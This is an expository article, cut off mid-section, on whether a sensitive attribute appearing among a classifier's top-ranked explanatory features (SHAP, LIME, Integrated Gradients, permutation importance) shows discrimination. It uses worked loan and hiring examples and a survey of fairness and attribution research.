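# Does a sensitive attribute among the top explanatory features show that a classifier discriminates?

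## What auditors infer from a ranked list of features

A bias audit examines whether an automated decision system treats people differently according to race, gender, religion or a similar characteristic. The system is often a classifier, a program fitted to past cases that sorts new cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Most modern classifiers are too complicated for an auditor to work out their decision rule by inspecting the program. Auditors therefore use explanation methods, which give each feature (an input such as income or age) a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to one prediction or to the model's predictions overall. Audits usually report a top-k list, which contains the k features with the largest attributions.

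Suppose the top three features listed for a bank's loan classifier are income, gender and years in current job, in that order. Gender is a sensitive attribute, meaning that decisions should not depend on it, by law or by the auditor's standard. Auditors commonly infer that the classifier discriminates because gender is near the top of the list. If the list had been income, savings and years in current job, they would commonly treat the classifier as fair.

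In *LimeOut*, Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli (2020) used an explicit rule to infer whether a classifier is fair from its ranked list of features. They counted a classifier as unfair if its ten most important features included a sensitive one. Otherwise, they counted it as fair and took no action. They tried the rule on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. One model's top ten included foreign-worker status in second place, possession of a registered telephone in fifth and sex in sixth, so they declared the model "process unfair". To fix it, they trained versions of the model that each left out one or all of these features, then averaged the versions' predictions. Foreign-worker status still ranked second in the averaged model's list, with about half its former score, so that model is also unfair under their rule.

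### Where the scores come from

Most explanation methods work by removing a feature and seeing what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 methods differ only in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they track, and how they summarise the feature's influence.

Occlusion is the simplest way to measure how much a feature affects the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applies it to image classifiers by covering part of the picture with a grey square and recording what happens to the output. In a table of loan data, the equivalent is overwriting one entry with zero or a default value.

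Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, such as gender, so that each applicant gets somebody else's value. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as the model's expected error after the shuffle divided by its expected error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that the shuffle doubles the error. Because the ratio only measures changes in accuracy, an audit that relies on it can miss a penalty against one group. Suppose gender is unrelated to repayment and to every other feature, but the model subtracts a fixed amount from every woman's score. Shuffling gender leaves the expected error unchanged, so the ratio is 1 even though the model lowers every woman's score.

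LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of one input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in expected output when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The method has to fill in values for the features not yet revealed, and the scores depend on whether those values preserve the correlations among features.

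Gradient methods use the slope of the output, which is how fast the score changes as one feature changes slightly. The slope at a single point can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input no credit, although the move from 0 to 2 produced the whole output. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies that average by the feature's change. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With several features, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the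 actual input and the output at the baseline.

Permutation importance scores the whole model at once. The other methods need a further step to do this, usually averaging the absolute values of a feature's attributions over many predictions. This averaging is also common far outside bias audits. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses mean absolute SHAP values over a test set to rank the molecular features behind its predictions. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues instead take the square root of the sum of the absolute values, and show the user a small set of predictions that together cover the important features.

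Averaging attributions combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. If gender has an attribution of 0.50 for 2 percent of applicants and zero for everyone else, its mean is 0.01, the same as that of a feature with an attribution of 0.01 for every applicant. Gender could easily miss a top-3 list while deciding the outcome for the applicants it does affect. For this reason, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, kept the attributions for individual people side by side, and in health data they found risk factors for death that were rare but strong. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter for the model as a whole but not for a given prediction, or the other way round.

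A list also describes only the model that the auditor ran, which is sometimes a stand-in for the real one. COMPAS is a proprietary score used in US courts for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race or on proxies for it. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls this reasoning unsound, because another model without race might fit the scores just as well. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) reports that for each fitted model with race, there was an almost equally accurate one without it. Fisher and colleagues found that among models that predicted COMPAS scores about equally well, the permutation ratio for race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Two auditors with good stand-ins for COMPAS could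 therefore disagree, with one reporting no reliance on race and sex and the other reporting a 56 percent rise in error when they are permuted.

### Reliance, proxies and disparity

Even when auditors have the right model, "discriminates" can mean several things. A classifier has direct reliance on gender if changing only the gender entry changes its output. Making that change and recording the result is called a flip test. A classifier has proxy reliance if its output depends on gender only through other features that carry information about gender, which are called proxies. An outcome disparity is a difference between groups in decisions or error rates, whatever its cause.

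A classifier can rely directly on a sensitive attribute without any disparity in its decisions. Suppose a loan classifier has two inputs, gender and a yes-or-no feature that half of the men and half of the women have. It approves men who have the feature and women who lack it. Half of each group gets a loan, yet flipping any applicant's gender reverses the decision. Proxies can also offset one another. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, so that approval rates are equal but the reasoning behind them differs by group.

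Conversely, a gap in approval rates does not show whether the classifier relies on the gender entry itself or on a correlated feature, which the auditor may consider legitimate, such as education in Ferrara's example. Gaps in error rates can arise even when the classifier relies on neither. Suppose a classifier approves exactly those applicants who have a certain feature, which half of the men and half of the women have. If that feature predicts repayment perfectly for men and not at all for women, the classifier rejects no creditworthy men but half of the creditworthy women, although neither its input nor its output carries any information about gender.

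*FairLay-ML* (2023), which presents a tool for finding and explaining unfair models, gives two examples showing that a top-k list can include or omit the sensitive attribute when a model is unfair. In a model of bank data that was highly unfair with respect to age, age was the second most influential feature. In a model of census incomes that was highly unfair with respect to gender, gender itself had little influence. The second most influential feature was the relationship status "husband", so an auditor who checked the list only for "gender" would have passed the model.

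### Different senses of irrelevance

Fairness criteria differ in much the same way. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proposes sorting them by what it would mean, under each criterion, for the sensitive attribute not to matter. The paper defines a null importance as a statement about a whole population that specifies what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. Under this scheme, nearly every familiar criterion corresponds to a different statement about the sensitive attribute.

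| Fairness criterion | What has to hold | Sense of "irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Predictions are statistically independent of the attribute | Marginal statistical |
| Equalized odds | Predictions are independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome | Conditional statistical |
| Equality of opportunity | The same, but only among people whose true outcome is positive | Conditional statistical, restricted |
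| Proxy fairness | A given feature carries no information about the attribute beyond what the other features carry | Conditional statistical, with the attribute as the target |
| Individual fairness | Around a given person, the output does not vary with the attribute | Local functional |
| Counterfactual fairness | Setting the attribute to another value, with all the consequences of doing so, leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged | Causal |

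Direct reliance belongs to the functional family. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature globally null in the functional sense if some rule that omits it gives the same output as the classifier for every possible input. A classifier relies directly on a feature if no such rule exists.

Their counterexamples show that a feature can be irrelevant in one sense and relevant in another. In one, a feature affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, as when gender affects occupation and occupation affects a credit score. Once occupation is known, gender adds nothing to a prediction of the score, and a flip test that holds occupation fixed finds no change. But an intervention on gender would change occupation and therefore the score, so gender does not meet the causal criterion for irrelevance. In another example, two features are exact copies and the model outputs their average. Either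 copy is statistically superfluous given the other, but both are functionally relevant because changing either one alone changes the output. With the second feature at 0, moving the first from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

These differences carry over to explanation methods, as the same paper found in simulations with 18 features and known rules. When the rule used pairs of near-identical features, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance gave high scores to both members of each pair. A method that drops a feature, retrains the model and compares the errors gave little importance to any of them, because the retrained model can use the remaining feature in the pair. If a loan model contained gender and a near-copy such as the applicant's title, an auditor who shuffled gender in the existing model and an auditor who deleted gender and retrained could reach opposite verdicts.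 Both would be correct, because they would be answering different questions.

A sensitive attribute missing from a top-3 list may still have a nonzero score, and even a score of zero does not prove that the model leaves the attribute unused. Integrated Gradients assigns zero to a feature if the output does not vary with it anywhere on the path from baseline to input, but it can also assign zero because positive and negative slopes along the path cancel. A plain gradient of zero covers only the point where it was measured. Under one causal version of the Shapley values behind SHAP, a feature's contributions can also cancel across different sets of known features, though Raskutti and colleagues add that nobody has shown this to be frequent in practice.

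### Objections to reading fairness off explanations

The two inferences are still popular. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 175 articles that make claims about explanations and fairness, found by searching databases, which returned 1,003 records, and following citations in both directions. It sorts the claims into seven types: that explanations help achieve fairness in general, let people report unfairness, help them analyse its sources, help them mitigate it, inform human judgements of fairness, improve people's perception of fairness, and let people put their own ideas of fairness into practice. Auditors who use a top-k list rely on the claim about reporting, to which the survey raises several objections.

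Some articles treat a low attribution for the sensitive attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues reply that a low attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for parity. Other features may encode the attribute, as "husband" encodes gender, so a model can violate parity even when the attribute's own attribution is low. Groups may also differ in the quantity that the model predicts. If one group has higher average credit scores, the model may have to use group membership to equalize approval rates, and the attribute will then have a high attribution even though the model satisfies demographic parity.

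Another objection is that treating any use of a sensitive attribute as unfair, and its disuse as fair, assumes a moral premise: that group differences in the remaining features come from personal choices and not from structural injustice. The survey gives the example of a model that predicts success at college from standardised tests. Applicants with money can pay for training and retakes, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account could be fairer. The survey adds that the premise is narrow even as a standard for fair procedure. Research on organisations lists consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and correctability among the parts of a fair process, and a list of features shows little about whether an applicant can get a mistake corrected.

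The remaining objections are about whether the explanation itself can be trusted. LIME and SHAP approximate a model's behaviour from its inputs and outputs, and in several studies researchers have built unfair models whose explanations look harmless, a practice known as fairwashing. Developers often choose the explanation method and write the report themselves, while the people affected by the decisions see only what the developers select.

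Proxies and differing base rates undermine the inference from a list to an outcome disparity. They mostly do not affect the narrower inference from a list to direct reliance, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the classifier uses the gender entry can accept both objections and still trust the list. Approximation error and manipulation do threaten that narrower inference. But showing that an explanation can hide reliance does not establish how often an auditor who follows the list will be wrong when nobody has rigged the model.

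### What "reliably" has to mean

Three quantities measure how accurately a method flags models that rely on a sensitive attribute. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of these models that the method flags. The false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) is the share of models without such reliance that it flags. The predictive value is the share of flagged models that do rely on the attribute. The same definitions apply to single predictions, and in either case the auditor must first say whether "reliance" means direct or proxy reliance.

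None of the three is enough on its own. For example, a method that flags every model has a perfect detection rate. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of the words the classifiers used. This detection rate is encouraging, but it does not measure how often LIME lists a word that the classifier does not use.

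The longer the list, the more likely it is to include a sensitive feature by chance. In the German loan data, Bhargava and colleagues treated three of 20 features as sensitive and looked for them in a top-10 list. If the ranking were random, at least one of the three would appear about 89 percent of the time. For their other dataset, of census incomes, which had 14 features, three of them sensitive, the figure is about 99 percent. Real rankings are not random, but a rule that flags nearly every model under a random ranking can do little to distinguish one model from another.

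The predictive value depends also on how common reliance is to begin with. Write π for the share of models that have it, d for the detection rate and a for the false-alarm rate. Then

predictive value = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

Suppose a method flags 90 percent of the models that rely on the sensitive attribute and 30 percent of those that don't. If half of all models rely on it, 75 percent of the flagged models do, and so do 12.5 percent of the unflagged ones. If only one model in ten relies on it, those shares fall to 25 percent and under 2 percent. The same list can therefore be poor grounds for accusing a model and decent grounds for clearing it, or the reverse, depending on how common reliance is among the models audited.

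All of these calculations require models whose reliance on the attribute is known, and real audits seldom have them. Experimenters therefore use planted reliance. They build dependence on the attribute into some models but not others, then count how often the explanation method flags the attribute in each group. This gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, but not π, the share of models in actual use that rely on the attribute. Without at least a rough estimate of π, auditors can't tell how likely a flagged model is to rely on the attribute.

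## Small models in which the ranking misleads

A list of features can mislead even when the attributions are exact and nobody has tampered with anything. Both conditions hold in the four small models below, but an auditor can easily draw a wrong conclusion about reliance or disparity. Each model is short enough to check by hand, so there is no doubt about what it relies on.

### The Shapley value for two features

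SHAP attributions are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company sharing its profit among its employees. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that employee joins each possible group of colleagues.

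To apply this to a classifier, let v(S) be its expected output when the features in the set S are the only known ones. With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them, and the Shapley value of feature 1 is the average of what it adds in each order:

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1,2}) − v({2})].

Swapping 1 and 2 gives φ₂. The two values add up to v({1,2}) − v(∅), the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. With n features, the contribution of feature i to a set S of other features has weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, which is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

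The formula doesn't specify how to compute v when a feature is missing. The interventional Shapley value averages the score over the missing feature's overall distribution, so v({1}) = E[f(x₁, X₂)]. The conditional Shapley value averages it over the distribution among people who share the known value, so v({1}) = E[f(x₁, X₂) | X₁ = x₁]. For example, if an applicant is known to be 70 but the length of their credit history is missing, the interventional version averages the score over everyone's credit histories, and the conditional version averages it over those of 70-year-olds.

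### Credit for an attribute that the model never reads

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The average output is ½. In the conditional version, knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, so v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}) all equal x₁. The unused feature therefore gets

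φ₂ = ½ (x₁ − ½) + ½ (x₁ − x₁) = x₁/2 − ¼,

which is ¼ when x₁ is 1 and −¼ when x₁ is 0. The used feature gets exactly the same. In the interventional version, learning x₂ leaves the expected output at ½, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets the whole difference, x₁ − ½.

Perfect copies are rare, but ordinary correlation has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a lender's score is simply the length of the applicant's credit history, x₁. Age, x₂, is the sensitive attribute and plays no part in the formula. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation r. The best guess of someone's credit history from age alone is then r·x₂, and the conditional values are

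φ₂ = ½ (r·x₂ − 0) + ½ (x₁ − x₁) = r·x₂/2 and φ₁ = x₁ − r·x₂/2.

When r = 0.8, for an applicant with an age of 2 and a credit history of 0.5, age gets 0.8 and credit history gets −0.3. Age therefore ranks first, and the only feature the model uses gets a negative value, even though an above-average credit history raised this applicant's score. The minus sign comes from the order in which age is revealed first. Given an age of 2, the expected credit history is 1.6, so revealing the actual 0.5 lowers the expected output by 1.1. The interventional values are 0 for age and 0.5 for credit history. A flip test is consistent with them, since changing the age entry never changes the score.

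This applicant is unusual, but the same reversal occurs for about 30 percent of applicants when r = 0.8. Age gets the larger attribution in absolute value whenever x₁ lies between 0 and r·x₂. The mean absolute attribution over all applicants is 0.32 for age and 0.58 for credit history. If the score also included savings, independent of the other two features and with a weight of 0.3, the mean for savings would be only 0.24, so age would rank above a feature that the model does use.

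The same thing happens with real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional value was zero, but its conditional value was not, because BMI is correlated with the features the model used. Including BMI among the features explained also lowered the importance of the others.

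Chen and colleagues see a use for conditional values in bias audits, where they can reveal when a linear model depends implicitly on a sensitive attribute that its developers deliberately left out. This dependence is proxy reliance, and an auditor would be wrong to treat the same value as evidence that the model takes the attribute as an input.

### Zero credit for an attribute that decides the outcome

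The opposite error can occur without any correlation. Suppose a bank scores applicants on two yes-or-no features, gender and home ownership, and approves anyone who scores above 0.5. Half of the applicants are women, and half of the women and half of the men own a home. Women score 0.6 if they own a home and 0.2 if they don't, while men score 0.4 if they own a home and 0.8 if they don't.

The average score is 0.5. For a woman who owns a home, revealing gender first lowers the expected score to 0.4, the average for women, a change of −0.1. Revealing home ownership first leaves the expected score at 0.5, the average for owners, and revealing gender then raises it to 0.6, a change of +0.1. The two changes average to zero, so gender's attribution is zero. Yet if the bank had recorded her as a man, her score would have been 0.4 and the bank would have refused the loan.

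| Applicant | Score | Score with gender flipped | Attribution of gender | Attribution of home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, owns a home | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Man, owns a home | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Woman, does not | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Man, does not | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Conditional Shapley values would be the same here because the features are independent. Gender's attribution is zero because a Shapley value combines a feature's effect for this applicant with its average effect over all applicants. Being a woman adds 0.2 to the score among home owners but subtracts 0.2 on average. In this model, a home-owning woman's attribution for gender is a quarter of the sum of these two effects, which is zero.

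The ranking also depends on which output the auditor explains. Many tree models produce log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and for some of these models the SHAP library explains log-odds by default. On that scale, gender gets −0.04 for the woman who owns a home, and home ownership gets 0.45. Gender's value is no longer zero, but it is still far down the list, and its negative sign suggests that being a woman counted against her when in fact it got her the loan. If the auditor explains the decision itself, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, both features get 0.25.

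Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a starker example. Their model has two binary features and outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. At the input (1, 1), the first feature gets a SHAP score of 0 and the second gets 0.25. But changing only the second feature leaves the output at 1, while changing only the first raises it to 1.5, so the ranking is backwards for this input. In another of their examples, with three features, the scores are 0, 0.08 and −0.5, and the feature with a score of 0 is again the only one that matters for the prediction.

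Létoffé and colleagues trace the fault to v, the expected output, rather than to Shapley's way of dividing credit. Their alternative starts from sets of features that guarantee the prediction when held at their current values, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of this kind, one that loses the guarantee if any feature is removed. In both examples, the only minimal set contains the first feature alone. They use this definition to build a different v and compute "corrected" SHAP scores from it. However, the guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of inputs, including those that no real applicant has.

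In the bank example, averaging over applicants keeps the auditor from missing gender. The mean absolute attribution is 0.1 for both gender and home ownership, so a list for the whole model would show them tied. Only an auditor who looked just at home owners would see an attribution of zero for gender every time.

Averaging attributions over the data does not always help. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The first feature's interventional value is zero at every point on the ring, and so is its average, although the output varies with that feature. Interventional values also depend on the model's output for combinations off the ring, and they used a linear program to choose those outputs so that the contributions to the first feature's value cancelled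 at every point on the ring. To avoid this problem, the auditor can shuffle every column of the data independently and compute the attributions for the shuffled rows. If a feature's exact value is zero for all the combinations that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature for any of them.

### An attribute that shares its work with a near-copy

In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, measuring importance by dropping a feature and retraining gave low scores to two nearly identical features, although the model used both. A small linear model shows how this happens.

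Code gender as +1 for men and −1 for women, in equal numbers, and code the title on the application form as +1 for "Mr" and −1 for "Ms". Suppose the two agree for 99 percent of applicants, which makes their correlation 0.98. A developer fits the score by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty favours sharing. Two weights of 0.5 have squares that add up to 0.5, while weights of 1 and 0 give nearly the same predictions at twice the penalty. If gender and title each have a covariance of 1 with the outcome, each gets the weight

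w = 1 / (1 + 0.98 + λ),

which is 0.5 when λ = 0.02. The score is then 0.5 × gender + 0.5 × title, or 1 for a typical man and −1 for a typical woman.

Retraining without gender gives title a weight of 1/1.02, or about 0.98. For 99 percent of applicants the prediction changes by only 0.02, and the correlation between the old and new predictions is 0.995. But the original model used gender directly. Changing a man's gender entry but not his title lowers his score from 1 to 0, halfway to a typical woman's score. Gender's interventional value for him is 0.5, which correctly reflects this use.

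The list itself becomes misleading when there are more near-copies. With five such features instead of two, all correlated with each other at 0.98, ridge regression gives each a weight of about 0.20. An independent yes-or-no feature with a weight of 0.3 would rank above all of them. A few more features like that would push gender out of a short list, even though flipping gender would still change every applicant's score by 0.4.

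Other training methods divide weight less evenly among correlated features. Chen and colleagues contrast the lasso, whose penalty tends to pick out a few features from a correlated group, with the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and spreads the weight. A developer's choice of penalty can therefore determine whether a model uses gender, even when the two resulting models would treat almost all applicants alike.

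With gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees one after another, chance may determine which of two near-copies of a feature ranks higher. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to a single model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features. In boosted trees, whichever near-copy the first tree splits on gets most of the credit. In an idealised model, the ratio of the larger attribution to the smaller is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.98, the ratio is about 25. Retraining with another random seed can therefore swap gender and title in the ranking. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had rankings unstable in this way.

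They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-copies as tied. This helps describe what a training procedure tends to produce. But the bank uses only one model, and the average does not show whether that model relies on gender heavily or barely at all.

### An attribute that narrows a gap

A numerical example illustrates Deck and colleagues' point that a model may need group membership to equalise outcomes. Suppose an employer scores applicants by years of recorded work experience. Men average 10 years and women average 7, a difference due entirely to career breaks. The employer believes these breaks don't affect how well people do the job, so the score adds 3 for women. Within each group, experience is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 years, and half of the applicants are women.

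Gender's interventional value is 3 × (1 − ½) = 1.5 for every woman and −1.5 for every man, so its mean absolute value is 1.5. Experience's is about 2.0, so gender ranks second, and it would stay in the top three even if the score included a dozen weaker features. The model does rely on gender, since changing only the gender entry moves the score by 3.

Men and women still have the same average score, 10. If the employer shortlists everyone above 10, half of the men and half of the women get through. Suppose an auditor sees gender in the list of top features and has it removed from the model. To keep the shortlist the same size, the employer lowers the cutoff to 8.5 years of recorded experience. About 77 percent of the men and 23 percent of the women then get through. Under LimeOut's top-ten rule, the employer would also have begun by removing gender.

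An auditor whose standard forbids any use of gender can still object to the original score. But it is a mistake to infer from gender's presence in the list that women are losing out.

The conditional value of gender is much smaller here, averaging about 0.46. The expected score given gender alone is 10 for either gender, so gender contributes only when it is revealed after experience. Conditional values thus give more weight to an attribute that the model doesn't use but that is correlated with the score, and less weight to an attribute that the model does use but whose effect offsets a correlation.

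### Which Shapley value is right?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them by treating the features as independent, which yields interventional values. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and that other researchers made SHAP worse when they tried to improve it by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

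Their argument separates a person's real characteristics from the entries that go into the program. In the world, age and credit history affect each other in complicated ways or share common causes. Inside the computer, the entries determine the output and do not affect one another. To find out what one entry does, an investigator should set it to a given value and leave the others distributed as they were. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set and not merely observed,

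E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where X_rest is drawn from the ordinary distribution of the remaining features. The right-hand side is the interventional v. Computing it takes no knowledge of how the characteristics are related in the world, which is a large practical advantage.

They also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphone sensors, and found the interventional values more accurate. This experiment is weaker evidence than the argument, because they measured accuracy against a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is the interventional value itself. The comparison shows how far the conditional values depart from that standard, but not whether the standard is right.

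Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on what the user wants to know. They describe interventional values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data", and illustrate each with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by one version of the Shapley value, then changed as many as ten of them, one after another, to the population mean. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This too follows largely from the set-up, because their model was linear on the log-odds scale, so setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly its interventional value. Still, the result has a practical use, since it shows that an applicant gains nothing by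 changing a feature that the model does not read.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a lasso model, the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did. A biologist would want all the promising genes near the top, regardless of which of several correlated genes the lasso picked. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net also helped interventional values find more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours.

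A bias audit can have either purpose, which is why the dispute matters here. Return to the two features that are always equal, and compare three models at the input (1, 1):

| Model | Interventional values of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| f = x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

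The three models give the same output for every person who exists and have the same conditional values, but their interventional values differ. If x₂ is gender, an auditor who wants to know whether the program reads it will learn nothing from the conditional column but can find out with a flip test. If the auditor wants to know whether decisions track gender, the differences in the interventional column don't matter, because every person gets the same decision from all three models.

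Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this the debate over indirect influence. On one side they place Adler and colleagues, who hold that a feature's information counts even when it reaches the model through other features. The classic case is redlining, in which a lender uses the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. On the other side they place Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. Kumar and colleagues consider both options problematic.

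The ranking by conditional values depends on which features the auditor includes. Suppose a score is the sum of contributions from two independent features, and that for a particular applicant gender contributes 0.5 and income 0.3. The auditor then adds the applicant's title from the form, which in this dataset matches gender perfectly. The model's predictions do not change, but the conditional values are now 0.3 for income, 0.25 for gender and 0.25 for title, so the redundant column has moved gender out of first place. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same function can disagree for this reason.

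Conditional values are also difficult to estimate. With 20 features, the exact calculation needs a distribution for each of more than a million subsets. Matching an applicant to real people soon fails, because few share the applicant's exact height, and fewer still share the same height, age and income. Analysts therefore fit additional models to estimate the distributions, and those models' errors carry over into the attributions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that existing packages do not provide confidence intervals with established coverage for the conditional importances they return.

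Interventional values avoid this but depend on inputs that may be impossible. If a medical model takes sex and pregnancy as inputs, the calculation includes pregnant men. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model's third feature is the product of the first two, and filling in the third at random almost always breaks that relation. The explanation therefore partly reflects how the model extrapolates to cases absent from its training data. A positive interventional value for gender could come entirely from such cases. Some analysts do not seem to object to impossible inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), they gave the highest clarity rating to a version that samples every missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible combinations.

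The interventional value is better than the conditional value for detecting direct reliance. It assigns no importance to an attribute that the model does not use, so the first of the four errors cannot occur, but the cancellation in the bank example still can. The conditional value does respond to proxy reliance, but a high value does not distinguish a proxy from direct use, and it can be low when direct reliance is strong, as with the employer's score. Chen and colleagues note that there are other ways to look for proxies, such as examining the correlations directly.

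### What common software computes

Many auditors use their software's default instead of making this choice themselves. In the Python library that accompanies SHAP, that default depends on the type of model and on what the user supplies.

For tree models, SHAP's default setting has been "auto" since version 0.47, according to its documentation. If the user provides a background dataset, the library computes interventional values. If not, it follows the branches of the trees and weights them by how many training examples went down each one. This second method approximates conditional values, except that it cannot give any credit to features outside the model, because, as Kumar and colleagues observe, the trees contain no information about them. An auditor looking for proxies for an attribute that the developers removed would get a value of zero for that attribute, however strong the proxies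 were.

For linear models, the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the component that fills in missing features, which the SHAP documentation calls a masker. The "Independent" and "Partition" maskers give interventional values, and the "Impute" masker gives conditional ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that KernelSHAP, the library's method for models of any type, is interventional by default. The shapr package specialises in conditional values.

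Two auditors could therefore disagree about the same applicant's score, even though the lender bases it only on credit history. One, using the Independent masker, would report 0 for age. The other, using shapr with an accurate estimate of the correlation, would report 0.8 and rank age first. Both could call their numbers Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey propose that studies state which version they used, since the two agree only when the features are independent. Ferrara computes both for prediction tasks on US census data, which lets readers see how much of an attribution depends on the choice.

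## What is proved about inferring reliance from attributions

Even auditors who agree on a version of the Shapley value may learn little from it about how a classifier responds to a sensitive attribute. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for flexible models such as neural networks, a family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

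### Completeness, linearity and a hypothesis test

An attribution method is complete if its attributions for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline. The baseline is the model's average output for SHAP and the output at a chosen reference input for Integrated Gradients.

Linearity applies to models that are sums, such as a loan score that adds separate contributions from age, income and savings. A linear method gives age the attribution it would get if age's contribution were the whole model. By completeness, that attribution is age's contribution for the applicant minus age's contribution at the baseline. Linearity and completeness therefore determine the attributions for any score of this form. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) derives the same formula for models that use a single feature, from completeness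 and the requirement that a feature with no effect gets zero attribution.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME, because they are not complete in general. It also does not cover conditional Shapley values, which can attribute to age a contribution that comes from credit history. But conditional values equal interventional ones whenever the features are independent, and the theorem does apply to interventional values, so this exclusion is no reason to prefer conditional values.

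Bilodeau and colleagues treat the auditor's inference as a hypothesis test. For an applicant aged 40, the null hypothesis could be that the score stays the same if the age entry changes by up to five years, and the alternative that the score changes. The auditor sees only the attributions and applies a rule to them, such as flagging the model if age is among the top three features.

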